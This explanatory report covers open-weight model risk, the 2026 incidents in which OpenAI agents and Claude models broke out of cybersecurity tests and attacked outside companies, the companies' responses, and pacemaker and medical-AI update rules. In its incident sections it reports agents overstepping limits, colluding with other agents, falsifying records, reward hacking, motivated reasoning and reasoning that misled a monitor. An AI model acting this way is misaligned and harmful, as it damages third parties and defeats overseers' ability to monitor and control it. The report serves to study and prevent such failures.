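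Publishing the weights also gives them to anyone who would otherwise have had to steal them. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do with the model or recall it. When a fault is discovered in a closed model, the developer can take it offline within hours, as happened with Fable 5 after the US government's order. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one.

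In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, and many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. Stating Anthropic's position in response, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. A ban on use by American businesses would do little against criminals, who are unlikely to operate through legitimate businesses.

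Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The second claim resembles the argument that Hugging Face's chief executive made after the attack on his company.

The balance between helping attackers and helping defenders may differ between fields. A defender who uses a model to find a software flaw can often fix it quickly and send the fix to every user. In biology, Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Evidence that open models help network defenders is therefore not enough to decide whether a model with advanced biological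 skills should be open.

Amodei proposed mandatory pre-release tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, both open and closed. For an open-weight model, a useful test would also have to measure what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals, because the developer cannot prevent their removal after release. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one possible way to make open models safer.

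Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in rules that make open release harder. Amodei denied that he wanted protection from competition. He argued that neither side should assume open models pose a greater risk or that they don't, and that testing should settle the question. The tests would have to apply worldwide to be effective. He thought China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because it would also benefit.

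The protection closed weights provide depends partly on how soon open models catch up. In November Amodei estimated that the gap between American and Chinese models was generally six to 12 months. In July he had written that large-scale distillation could reduce it to a few months. He is a competitor who supports export controls on chips, and his estimates compare countries rather than open and closed models. But many of the Chinese companies he accuses of distillation publish their weights, so the figures give a rough idea of how long open models take to catch up.

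If the estimates are right, an attacker who cannot steal a leading American model may be able to download one of similar ability within a year. A government competing for a military lead might still spend heavily to steal the model months earlier, while a criminal can wait. An open-weight developer adds little danger by releasing a model no more capable than those already available, but the first to release a model with a dangerous ability decides for everyone that the ability will be publicly available.

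## How OpenAI and Anthropic responded when models broke out of tests

Developers need to know what a model can do before deciding how closely to guard it or whether to publish its weights. To measure how well a model can hack, they have to let it try, so they switch off some of its safeguards and rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep it away from real systems. In 2026 this arrangement failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and models under test broke into other companies' computers. Both developers then stopped some testing and training while they worked on their security and their models' alignment.

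### Why developers test without safeguards

A model that refuses to write an attack program gets the same score as a model that can't write one. A test with the filters on would show how well the filters work, but not what someone could do with a stolen or jailbroken copy. OpenAI says it needs to know a model's full ability so it can design suitable safeguards before release.

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve secret text, called the flag. OpenAI ran such tests on models made less likely to refuse requests, without the filters, standing instructions and automated reviewer that its products have. Anthropic switched off its filters and monitoring but used models that had been through their normal safety training, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity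 evaluations* (2026).

Test conditions also encourage behaviour that can lead to an escape. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that cybersecurity tests favour models that persist, probe their surroundings and find ways round obstacles, and that developers run these tests many thousands of times.

Complete isolation would be safer, but it would limit what a test can measure. Some of OpenAI's agents needed to install software, so the company gave them an internal service that could fetch it from the internet. OpenAI says its controls "balanced security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

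### The attack on Hugging Face

The behaviour behind the July attack began two months earlier, in training. On 12 May an OpenAI agent could not complete a task because it could not access a file of protein data. It left a note in the software service asking other agents to upload the file. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but others found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders responsible for responding to security incidents did not learn how significant this was.

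On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff traced it to agents taking a test called ExploitGym and using the message board, but those on call decided that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the software service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

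METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which set up a new message board. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

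OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, after an investigation in which commercial models' safeguards had blocked requests for help. On 19 July OpenAI detected a separate intrusion by its agents into its own research systems, and the next day it linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack.

#### Why the agents attacked

Some ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

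Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked another company, and METR found that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

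The agents' reasoning traces show that many recognised the attack as outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated another agent's "GO" message as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals.

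METR's review did not cover the earlier events in training or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says this took out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

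METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two findings may concern different records, but it remains unclear which records agents can alter, and investigators who rely on those records need to know.

### Anthropic's three breaches, and a fourth

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All three incidents involved test environments built by an outside company, Irregular. A misconfiguration had left internet access open, so Claude did not have to break out of a sandbox. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but not which systems it was allowed to attack.

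| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's credentials | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
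| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed to open an account, which required an email address. Getting the email address required a phone number, so it tried to obtain money for one. When that failed, it found an email provider that did not require a phone number. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

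The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, and neither had Anthropic. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar noted that the earliest known breach had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement. In August Anthropic found a fourth breach, committed in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

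### Separating the security failure from the alignment failure

In July Anthropic considered the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It reasoned that Claude had been misinformed about its surroundings and had attacked what it took to be part of the exercise. On 31 August the company instead blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and recklessness. Motivated reasoning meant interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and recklessness meant being willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

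In September Anthropic published the experiments behind this conclusion. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

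The experiments support the charge of motivated reasoning, because a model that had only been misled should have changed course as the evidence improved. They do not establish what Mythos 5 "believed", because a reasoning trace may leave things out and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The company said it should not have based such strong claims in July on what Claude had written about itself.

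The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, which suggests that clearer instructions would have helped. The internal research model had stopped its attack, which Anthropic cited in July as a hopeful sign, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so the original result may have been luck.

#### Alignment training that Anthropic left out

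Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it found that its choice between two versions of the model had probably made the behaviour worse. Anthropic trained the first version on a few kinds of task designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that this training made the model lazy. The second version, trained without these tasks, scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

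Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later comparison, it scored biased reasoning (its new name for motivated reasoning) from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained on more of the alignment tasks averaged about 2.8. Usability had taken priority over alignment, and the resulting model was harder for security measures to contain.

### An experiment with a model trained to cheat

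Both companies suspect that models learned some of this behaviour from faulty training tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model may get a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. If the scoring program does not detect the cheating, training reinforces it. OpenAI reviewed a training run behind its internal model and found that several kinds of cheating had become more common as the run went on. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a high reward.

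Such a pattern cannot show that cheating in training causes attacks later. To test whether it does, Anthropic trained an Opus model on 80 real sets of training tasks in which models had cheated or could have cheated. It then put the model in simulated scenarios where another language model made up the result of every command, so no real system was at risk.

In these simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked both internal and outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, to give advice on making biological weapons. The same model misbehaved less before the extra training, as did several publicly available Claude models.

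One scenario was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic made the weaknesses easy to exploit because it wanted to measure willingness rather than skill. The model that was trained to cheat attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, but eight ordinary Claude models never did.

The comparison is good evidence that a habit of cheating can spread from training tasks to much more harmful acts. It does not show how much cheating is needed, because every set of tasks in the experiment was open to cheating, whereas a check in spring 2026 had found faults of various kinds in just over 10% of the sets Anthropic used for its products. The 0% result also does not show that the ordinary models are safe, since one of them, Mythos 5, had already broken into a real company's systems by another route.

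A simulation modelled on that incident gave more worrying results. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which in this case was true. Anthropic is therefore unsure how they would behave in a real system.

### Whether a better sandbox or better alignment would have been enough

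Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. A working sandbox would have been enough to prevent them, whatever the models were inclined to do. OpenAI's case is harder because the company had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. A sandbox without those flaws would have stopped the attack, but no developer can be sure it has found every flaw.

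Sandboxes also can't help when a test needs the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Models that respected the limits of their task would have prevented the harm in all these cases, but they would have had to do so in nearly every run. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. The company did not say how many runs had internet access, so the rate among those that did may be much higher. Even a model that fails this rarely will probably cause a breach if a developer runs it tens of thousands of times without a secure sandbox. At OpenAI, the agents that refused to join the attack did not stop it, because hundreds of others went ahead.

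Either remedy could have prevented most of the damage if it had worked perfectly. Neither can be relied on to work perfectly, so both companies have added monitoring that can interrupt a test. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning traces but had not used them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

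Readable reasoning helped OpenAI's monitors, but it misled one of Anthropic's, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

The filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the attacks, but they would also have made the test impossible, because the instructions to hack were enough to trigger them. Anthropic's new filter for tests instead looks for attempts to escape the test environment or for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The model can still hack the intended target, so the developer can measure its hacking ability without giving up all protection.

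### Pauses and staff moves

The responses overlapped, but not all of them were reactions to the July incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Begins a security drive that moves about 150 product engineers, and freezes changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Stops ExploitGym and sharply restricts its research systems' network access |
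| 23 July | Anthropic | Stops all cybersecurity tests |
| 25 July | OpenAI | Stops all training and use of the internal model and models derived from it |
| By 26 August | OpenAI | Has paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| By 31 August | Anthropic | Has resumed internal and outside cybersecurity tests, and most of the reinforcement learning it had paused |
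| 30 November | Anthropic | Announces a delay of at least six weeks to its next model |

Anthropic moved 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It says this effort began in early April, when it decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, though ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the transfer as part of the company's response to the breaches. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

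The drive reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that held model weights or customer data. It also blocked outgoing traffic from Anthropic's computing clusters by default. But Anthropic had concentrated on protecting its own systems, and the drive overlooked tests, which put people outside the company at risk. It especially overlooked tests in outside companies' environments, where the breaches took place.

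The April freeze helped alignment because Anthropic used the month to rebuild its checks on training tasks and repair faulty ones. It had been producing tasks faster than it could check them. Reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings about bad tasks as false alarms.

OpenAI's changes dealt with both causes. It required monitoring of reasoning traces in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June procedure had allowed them to let the test continue. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them.

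These measures slowed research. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". In August it reported substantial engineering work and delays to its most advanced research, but did not quantify either.

### What outside testers must do now

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to new practices. By default, a test runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. The tester first has the model try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester should also confirm that each task has a solution, since models that can't complete a task often start looking outside it.

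The instructions must specify which systems the model may attack, and they must forbid internet access ("You should not access the internet") rather than claim that there is none ("You do not have internet access"). The order still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, but the claim becomes false, and a false claim of this kind may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real. Finally, a monitor must watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end the exercise if the model exceeds its permissions.

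The rules make each test slower and more expensive to prepare. Stopping outside tests altogether can leave a developer with less evidence for deciding which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic says its partners provide an independent assessment of its models and more varied scenarios than it could build alone. Its halt lasted less than six weeks, but a developer that keeps training during such a halt may end up with a model whose abilities no outsider has measured.

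Outside testers can also find problems that a developer missed, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5. ITPro later carried a report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release, the first time it had left the institute out. An independent check would have been especially useful because Mythos 5.1's predecessor had behaved worst in Anthropic's own simulations.

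### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the company's model weights and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had caused the delay and that the company was holding itself to a higher standard.

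Transferring more than 100 technical employees was part of the same effort. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not change the availability of Anthropic's existing models.

Weight security and alignment did not hinder each other here. Engineers could build the restricted computing clusters while researchers worked on alignment, and both groups benefited from a later start. Both efforts may still have needed some of the same people, but the main drawbacks were slower research at Anthropic and, potentially, lower revenue.

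Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead, and about 12% to 23% of the lead over Chinese developers, which he put at six to 12 months. But a later start may delay the finished model by less than that if better preparation makes training go more smoothly. He also admitted that while Anthropic has more influence over other companies' safety practices when it leads, staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

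Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, argues that the delay is small and self-serving. Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model for four months, from February to June. It also kept releasing products during the autumn, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. On this view, Anthropic postponed a training run that nobody outside the company could see and gave up nothing it could have sold that quarter.

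The charge of self-interest rests mainly on timing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei's essay appeared 11 days later. The shares rose about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches concedes that the essay may not explain the rise, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. In its share prospectus on 26 October, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce revenue. Tech Trenches accepts that the disclosure makes a real delay likely, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

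The prospectus weakens the suggestion that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity, although the company may still have chosen a good moment to publicise it. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defended the company on other grounds, arguing that the delay was only one of several costly steps, including moving researchers from improving models' abilities to safety work.

Tech Trenches' objection about verification is harder to answer. Outsiders never saw the original November date, and Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. Another promise has the same problem. Anthropic says that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research into more capable models. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

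Embedded evaluators could check the dates and the classification of research if Anthropic let them publish their findings. They would also need a standard for judging the January start. In April, Anthropic set criteria that each team in its security drive had to meet before normal work resumed. If it published similar criteria for its next model, outsiders could judge whether the six weeks had achieved their purpose.

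## Security updates over years of service in heart implants and medical AI

Makers of heart implants have less freedom than Anthropic, which could postpone a model it had not yet trained. Security flaws in implants often come to light when the devices are already inside patients, where they stay for years. Fixing a flaw then means changing the software of a device that may be keeping someone alive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published the risks of one such fix in 2017. It now has rules on how manufacturers may update medical AI as well.

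### Access in an emergency

A pacemaker sends small electrical signals to the heart when it beats too slowly. An implanted defibrillator can also give a strong shock to end a dangerously fast rhythm. Doctors read and adjust both by radio, using an external device called a programmer. Older implants had a radio range of about eight centimetres, but by 2008 newer ones worked over several metres. *Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008) examined how designers could protect this link without endangering patients.

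They imagined an unconscious patient arriving alone at an emergency room, perhaps abroad. With the implants of the time, staff could use standard equipment to identify the device, read the patient's recent heart data and change the settings. They might need to switch a defibrillator off before an operation, since a shock could injure the surgeons. If the implant accepted commands only from people the patient had approved, and nobody else could detect it, an attacker with a stolen device programmer would be locked out. But so would the emergency staff, who might not even know the implant was there. A back door for emergency equipment would give the staff access, but an attacker could learn to use it too.

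Halperin and colleagues considered several compromises. In one, the hospital's programmer would read the implant's serial number, contact the manufacturer or the patient's usual clinic, and receive temporary permission. This leaves the decision with someone who can check the request, but a slow or broken internet connection could delay treatment. The implant would also have to reveal its serial number to strangers, who could use it to track the patient.

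Alternatively, implants could accept any commercial programmer with a valid certificate, a digital proof of identity that expires after a set time. A stolen programmer would then work only until its certificate expired. The implant would also need a reliable clock. Halperin and colleagues had recently seen a defibrillator that recorded two events from 2007 as happening in 2005, and an implant with a clock that far behind would accept certificates that had expired long ago. Requiring a doctor's smart card as well would make stolen programmers less useful, but it could slow emergency care.

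Other proposals use physical closeness as evidence of permission. A doctor might have to hold a wand near the patient's chest from time to time, so that the implant stops accepting commands once the patient leaves the clinic. Patients could also wear a bracelet printed with an encryption key that an ambulance crew could read, but a patient who left it at home might not get urgent care.

Strong encryption also uses energy, and the implants' batteries lasted only five to seven years. Replacing an implant requires surgery, which can cause serious infection. A phone or watch could do most of the computation instead. If that device were missing, the implant might accept commands from anyone so that doctors could still help. An attacker would then only have to separate the patient from the device.

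Logs and alarms could help protect an implant without locking anyone out. The implant could record who changed each setting, in a log that nobody could alter unnoticed, and vibrate whenever a programmer connected. A patient who felt the vibration in a supermarket would know something was wrong. These measures might deter attackers but would not stop a determined one.

All of these designs need a rule for when the implant can't tell a doctor from an attacker. Halperin and colleagues suggested that the implant might relax its checks in an emergency, because help from an unverified person would probably do less harm than no help. The emergency code for the cockpit door is based on similar reasoning. The problem remains, and James, Schmitt and colleagues, in *Balancing Security and Safety*, consider the tension most acute in emergencies, when normal ways of checking identity no longer work.

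A workable design may also fail because patients dislike it. Tamara Denning and colleagues interviewed 13 people with heart implants about eight mock-ups of security systems. Some systems were technically sound but undesirable to the patients, according to the study's abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *Security for Implantable Medical Devices*.

### The 2017 pacemaker update

In 2016 the research company MedSec and the investment firm Muddy Waters Capital reported security flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. Abbott bought St. Jude in 2017 and that August released new firmware, the software built into a device, for the affected pacemakers. The FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) put the number of these devices at 465,000 in the United States. SC Magazine's *Abbott Laboratories securing vulnerable pacemakers with firmware and software updates*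 cited a BBC figure of 745,000 worldwide.

The flaws could have let an unauthorised person send commands to a pacemaker, run down its battery or change how it paced the heart. An attacker would have had to be near the patient and have considerable skill, according to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency. With the new firmware, a pacemaker requires proof of authorisation from any device that tries to communicate with it.

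Installation took about three minutes and required a visit to a clinic. During those minutes, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute, and it then returned to the patient's own settings. The FDA published how often St. Jude's earlier firmware updates had gone wrong. Multiplying those rates by 465,000 gives the failures to expect if every affected American had the update:

| Malfunction | Published rate | Expected among 465,000 patients |
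|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, after which the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

A pacemaker that reloads its old firmware still works, but it keeps the security flaws. A complete loss of function is most dangerous for patients who depend on the device for most of their heartbeats. The estimate of 14 complete failures is also uncertain, because the low rate behind it may be based on only a few failures and a new update may behave differently from earlier ones. At that rate, a trial would need about 100,000 installations to have a 95% chance of producing at least one complete failure.

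The FDA and Abbott advised against removing the pacemakers. They asked doctors to discuss the update with patients at the next scheduled visit, taking into account how much the patient depended on the device, how old it was and what the patient wanted. For patients who depended on pacing, doctors were to consider doing the update at a facility that could provide temporary pacing and a replacement device. Doctors were also to save a copy of the settings and check the pacemaker after the update.

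### Why nobody could calculate the chance of an attack

To judge whether the update would reduce a patient's total risk, a doctor also needed to know how likely someone was to attack the pacemaker. St. Jude could count failed updates, but the FDA knew of no patient harmed by an attack that used these flaws.

That zero is a less reliable guide to future harm than most medical statistics. If attacks struck patients independently and none of 465,000 had suffered one, the rate over that period would be below about three in 465,000, with 95% confidence. Three harmed patients is fewer than 14 complete failures, which seems to count against the update. But the calculation assumes that future attackers will behave like past ones, and the rate could rise suddenly if someone wrote an attack tool and shared it. It also assumes that doctors would recognise an attack, and *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath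 for Connected Medical Devices* warns that an attacker could trigger heart problems stealthily.

A doctor could still calculate how likely an attack would have to be to justify the update. Let u be the chance that the update disables the pacemaker, a the yearly chance of an equally harmful attack, and T the number of years the device will remain in use. If the update prevents all such attacks, it lowers the total risk when

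a × T > u

If the risk of a failed update (u) is 0.003% and the device has six years of service left, the update is worthwhile if attackers would otherwise harm more than five patients in a million each year. With one year left, the threshold is 30 in a million. Patients face the risk of a failed update once but the risk of an attack every year, so the case for updating is strongest for people with new devices.

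### How doctors and patients decided

Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA called the risk from the flaws "unacceptable", but the agency could not order patients to get the update. She also warned doctors not to assume that hacking was too unlikely to matter. Some hospitals recommended against the update anyway, according to Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*.

Steven Zweibel of Hartford Hospital put a patient's chance of being hacked at one in a billion. If that were right, an attack would be 30,000 times less likely than a complete failure during the update, but no data supported the figure. John Mandrola, a heart specialist in Louisville, discussed the update only with patients who asked, so his other patients had no part in a decision the FDA wanted doctors to share with them. John Lando, a retired man in New York, also thought an attack unlikely but chose the update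 because he would "rather be safe than sorry".

Patients may struggle to make this comparison even when a doctor explains it. In *Beyond Clinical Risk*, Thompson, Sweet and colleagues tested how 2,666 participants made choices about connected devices, because it was unclear how people weigh abstract, changing threats against definite medical benefits.

By October 2017, the FDA had received at least 12 reports of malfunctions during the update, none involving serious harm. Cardiovascular Business later reported that about a quarter of 10,854 patients in one study chose to have the update, as did six of 155 patients (3.9%) in a Canadian study. Younger patients and those with more recent implants were more likely to accept it, which is consistent with the calculation above.

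*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites the same 25% uptake, probably from the same study, and adds that researchers observed no pacing failures. This is reassuring about common faults but is weak evidence about rare ones, since about 2,700 updates would produce only 0.08 complete failures on average at the published rate. Meanwhile, three-quarters of the patients in the larger study kept pacemakers with known security flaws.

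An update in April 2018 involved less of a conflict between safety and security. Some of Abbott's defibrillators could suddenly lose battery power, which might prevent them from delivering a life-saving shock. According to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, the new firmware made the device vibrate to warn the patient and also fixed security flaws. Even patients who saw little reason to guard against hackers had a medical reason to accept the update.

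Doctors could disable radio communication in defibrillators that could not take the new firmware. This blocks attacks by radio, but it also stops the remote monitoring that can reveal an irregular heartbeat or a failing battery. US Vice President Dick Cheney's doctors had made the same choice in 2007. He was a more likely target than most patients and presumably had a doctor close by.

### Rules for updating medical AI

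Abbott's pacemaker update was meant to leave the medical treatment unchanged. A company that retrains a medical AI model often wants to change its output, for example to make it more accurate on images from a new scanner. Studies of the old version then no longer prove that the new one is safe. Releasing a fix quickly is better for security, but gathering new evidence of safety takes time.

For planned changes, the FDA uses a predetermined change control plan. Its current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a manufacturer describe:

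- the changes it intends to make
- how it will develop, test and release them
- how they could affect the device's benefits and risks.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Ropes & Gray, 2024), a law firm's note on an earlier version of the guidance, suggested that this would particularly help AI devices designed to evolve over time. Some modifications still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

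Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since 29 March 2023, covers medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page. The manufacturer must have a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale. It must fix known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular schedule and critical ones as soon as possible. It must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the software's components.

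The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, advises manufacturers on meeting these duties. It defines cybersecurity as part of device safety and separates changes that may affect cybersecurity from those that are unlikely to. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the new version made only minor changes to match revised quality management rules. Section 524B is binding, unlike the guidance.

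### One medical AI model under both sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a program that flags brain scans likely to show bleeding, so that a radiologist reads them first. Its change control plan lets it retrain the model for new scanners, provided the new version finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a reserved set of scans and does not raise too many false alarms. The retrained model finds 386 of 400 bleeds, or 96.5%, and passes the test for false alarms, so the company can release it without a new application.

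A month later, someone discovers a critical flaw in a component that opens image files. An attacker could use a specially prepared scan to take over a hospital computer. The company checks its bill of materials, finds the component and has to replace it as soon as possible.

The model's weights stay the same, but the replacement might round brightness values differently, which could change what the model detects. The company can run the reserved scans through both versions of the software and compare the results. If the results are identical, the earlier evidence of accuracy probably still applies. Otherwise, the company needs to measure accuracy again, and hospitals may have to isolate the program from the rest of their network in the meantime.

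A flaw in the model itself would be harder to fix. For example, an attacker might be able to hide a bleed by slightly altering a scan. Adversarial training might help, but it could also make the model miss more bleeds on unaltered scans. If the retrained model found only 94% of bleeds, it would fail the plan's test. Even if it passed, a plan written for new scanners might not cover retraining against attacks, and the company would have to work out whether it needed a new application. Including this kind of retraining in the original plan, with its own tests, could save time later.

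With 400 bleeds in the test and a true detection rate of 95%, chance alone can move the measured rate by about two percentage points in either direction. A security patch that lowers the true rate by less than that could easily pass, so the company and hospitals would have to keep checking results after release.

### When an update weakens a language model's safeguards

Because a brain-scan program has one task, its maker can decide in advance which errors to measure. No test can cover all the uses of a general language model, and an update can change the model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend.

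In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It began withdrawing the update three days after release, and later said it would consider blocking future releases over such concerns even when the measurements looked good.

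Further training can also have more dangerous side effects, as it did for the Opus model that Anthropic trained on tasks where it could cheat. That experiment was not an ordinary update, but it shows that even training with a narrow purpose can make earlier evidence of safe behaviour outdated.

Repeating the old tests may not reveal the problem. Anthropic's usual alignment tests gave little warning of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The company measured it with a more specific test only after the breaches. Developers therefore have to add tests as they discover new kinds of failure, and ideally run them on older models still in use.

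A new model can also make an unchanged safeguard less effective. For example, a monitor that reads reasoning traces could miss more misconduct by GPT-6 Astra than by its predecessor. Developers would not detect this if they retested only the model.

Filters are easier and quicker to update because they are separate from the model. Anthropic could rewrite the rules for Fable 5's biology filter without retraining the model, so earlier evidence about the model's behaviour remained relevant. Similarly, the brain-scan company could replace a component without retraining its model.

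### Rolling back and retiring models

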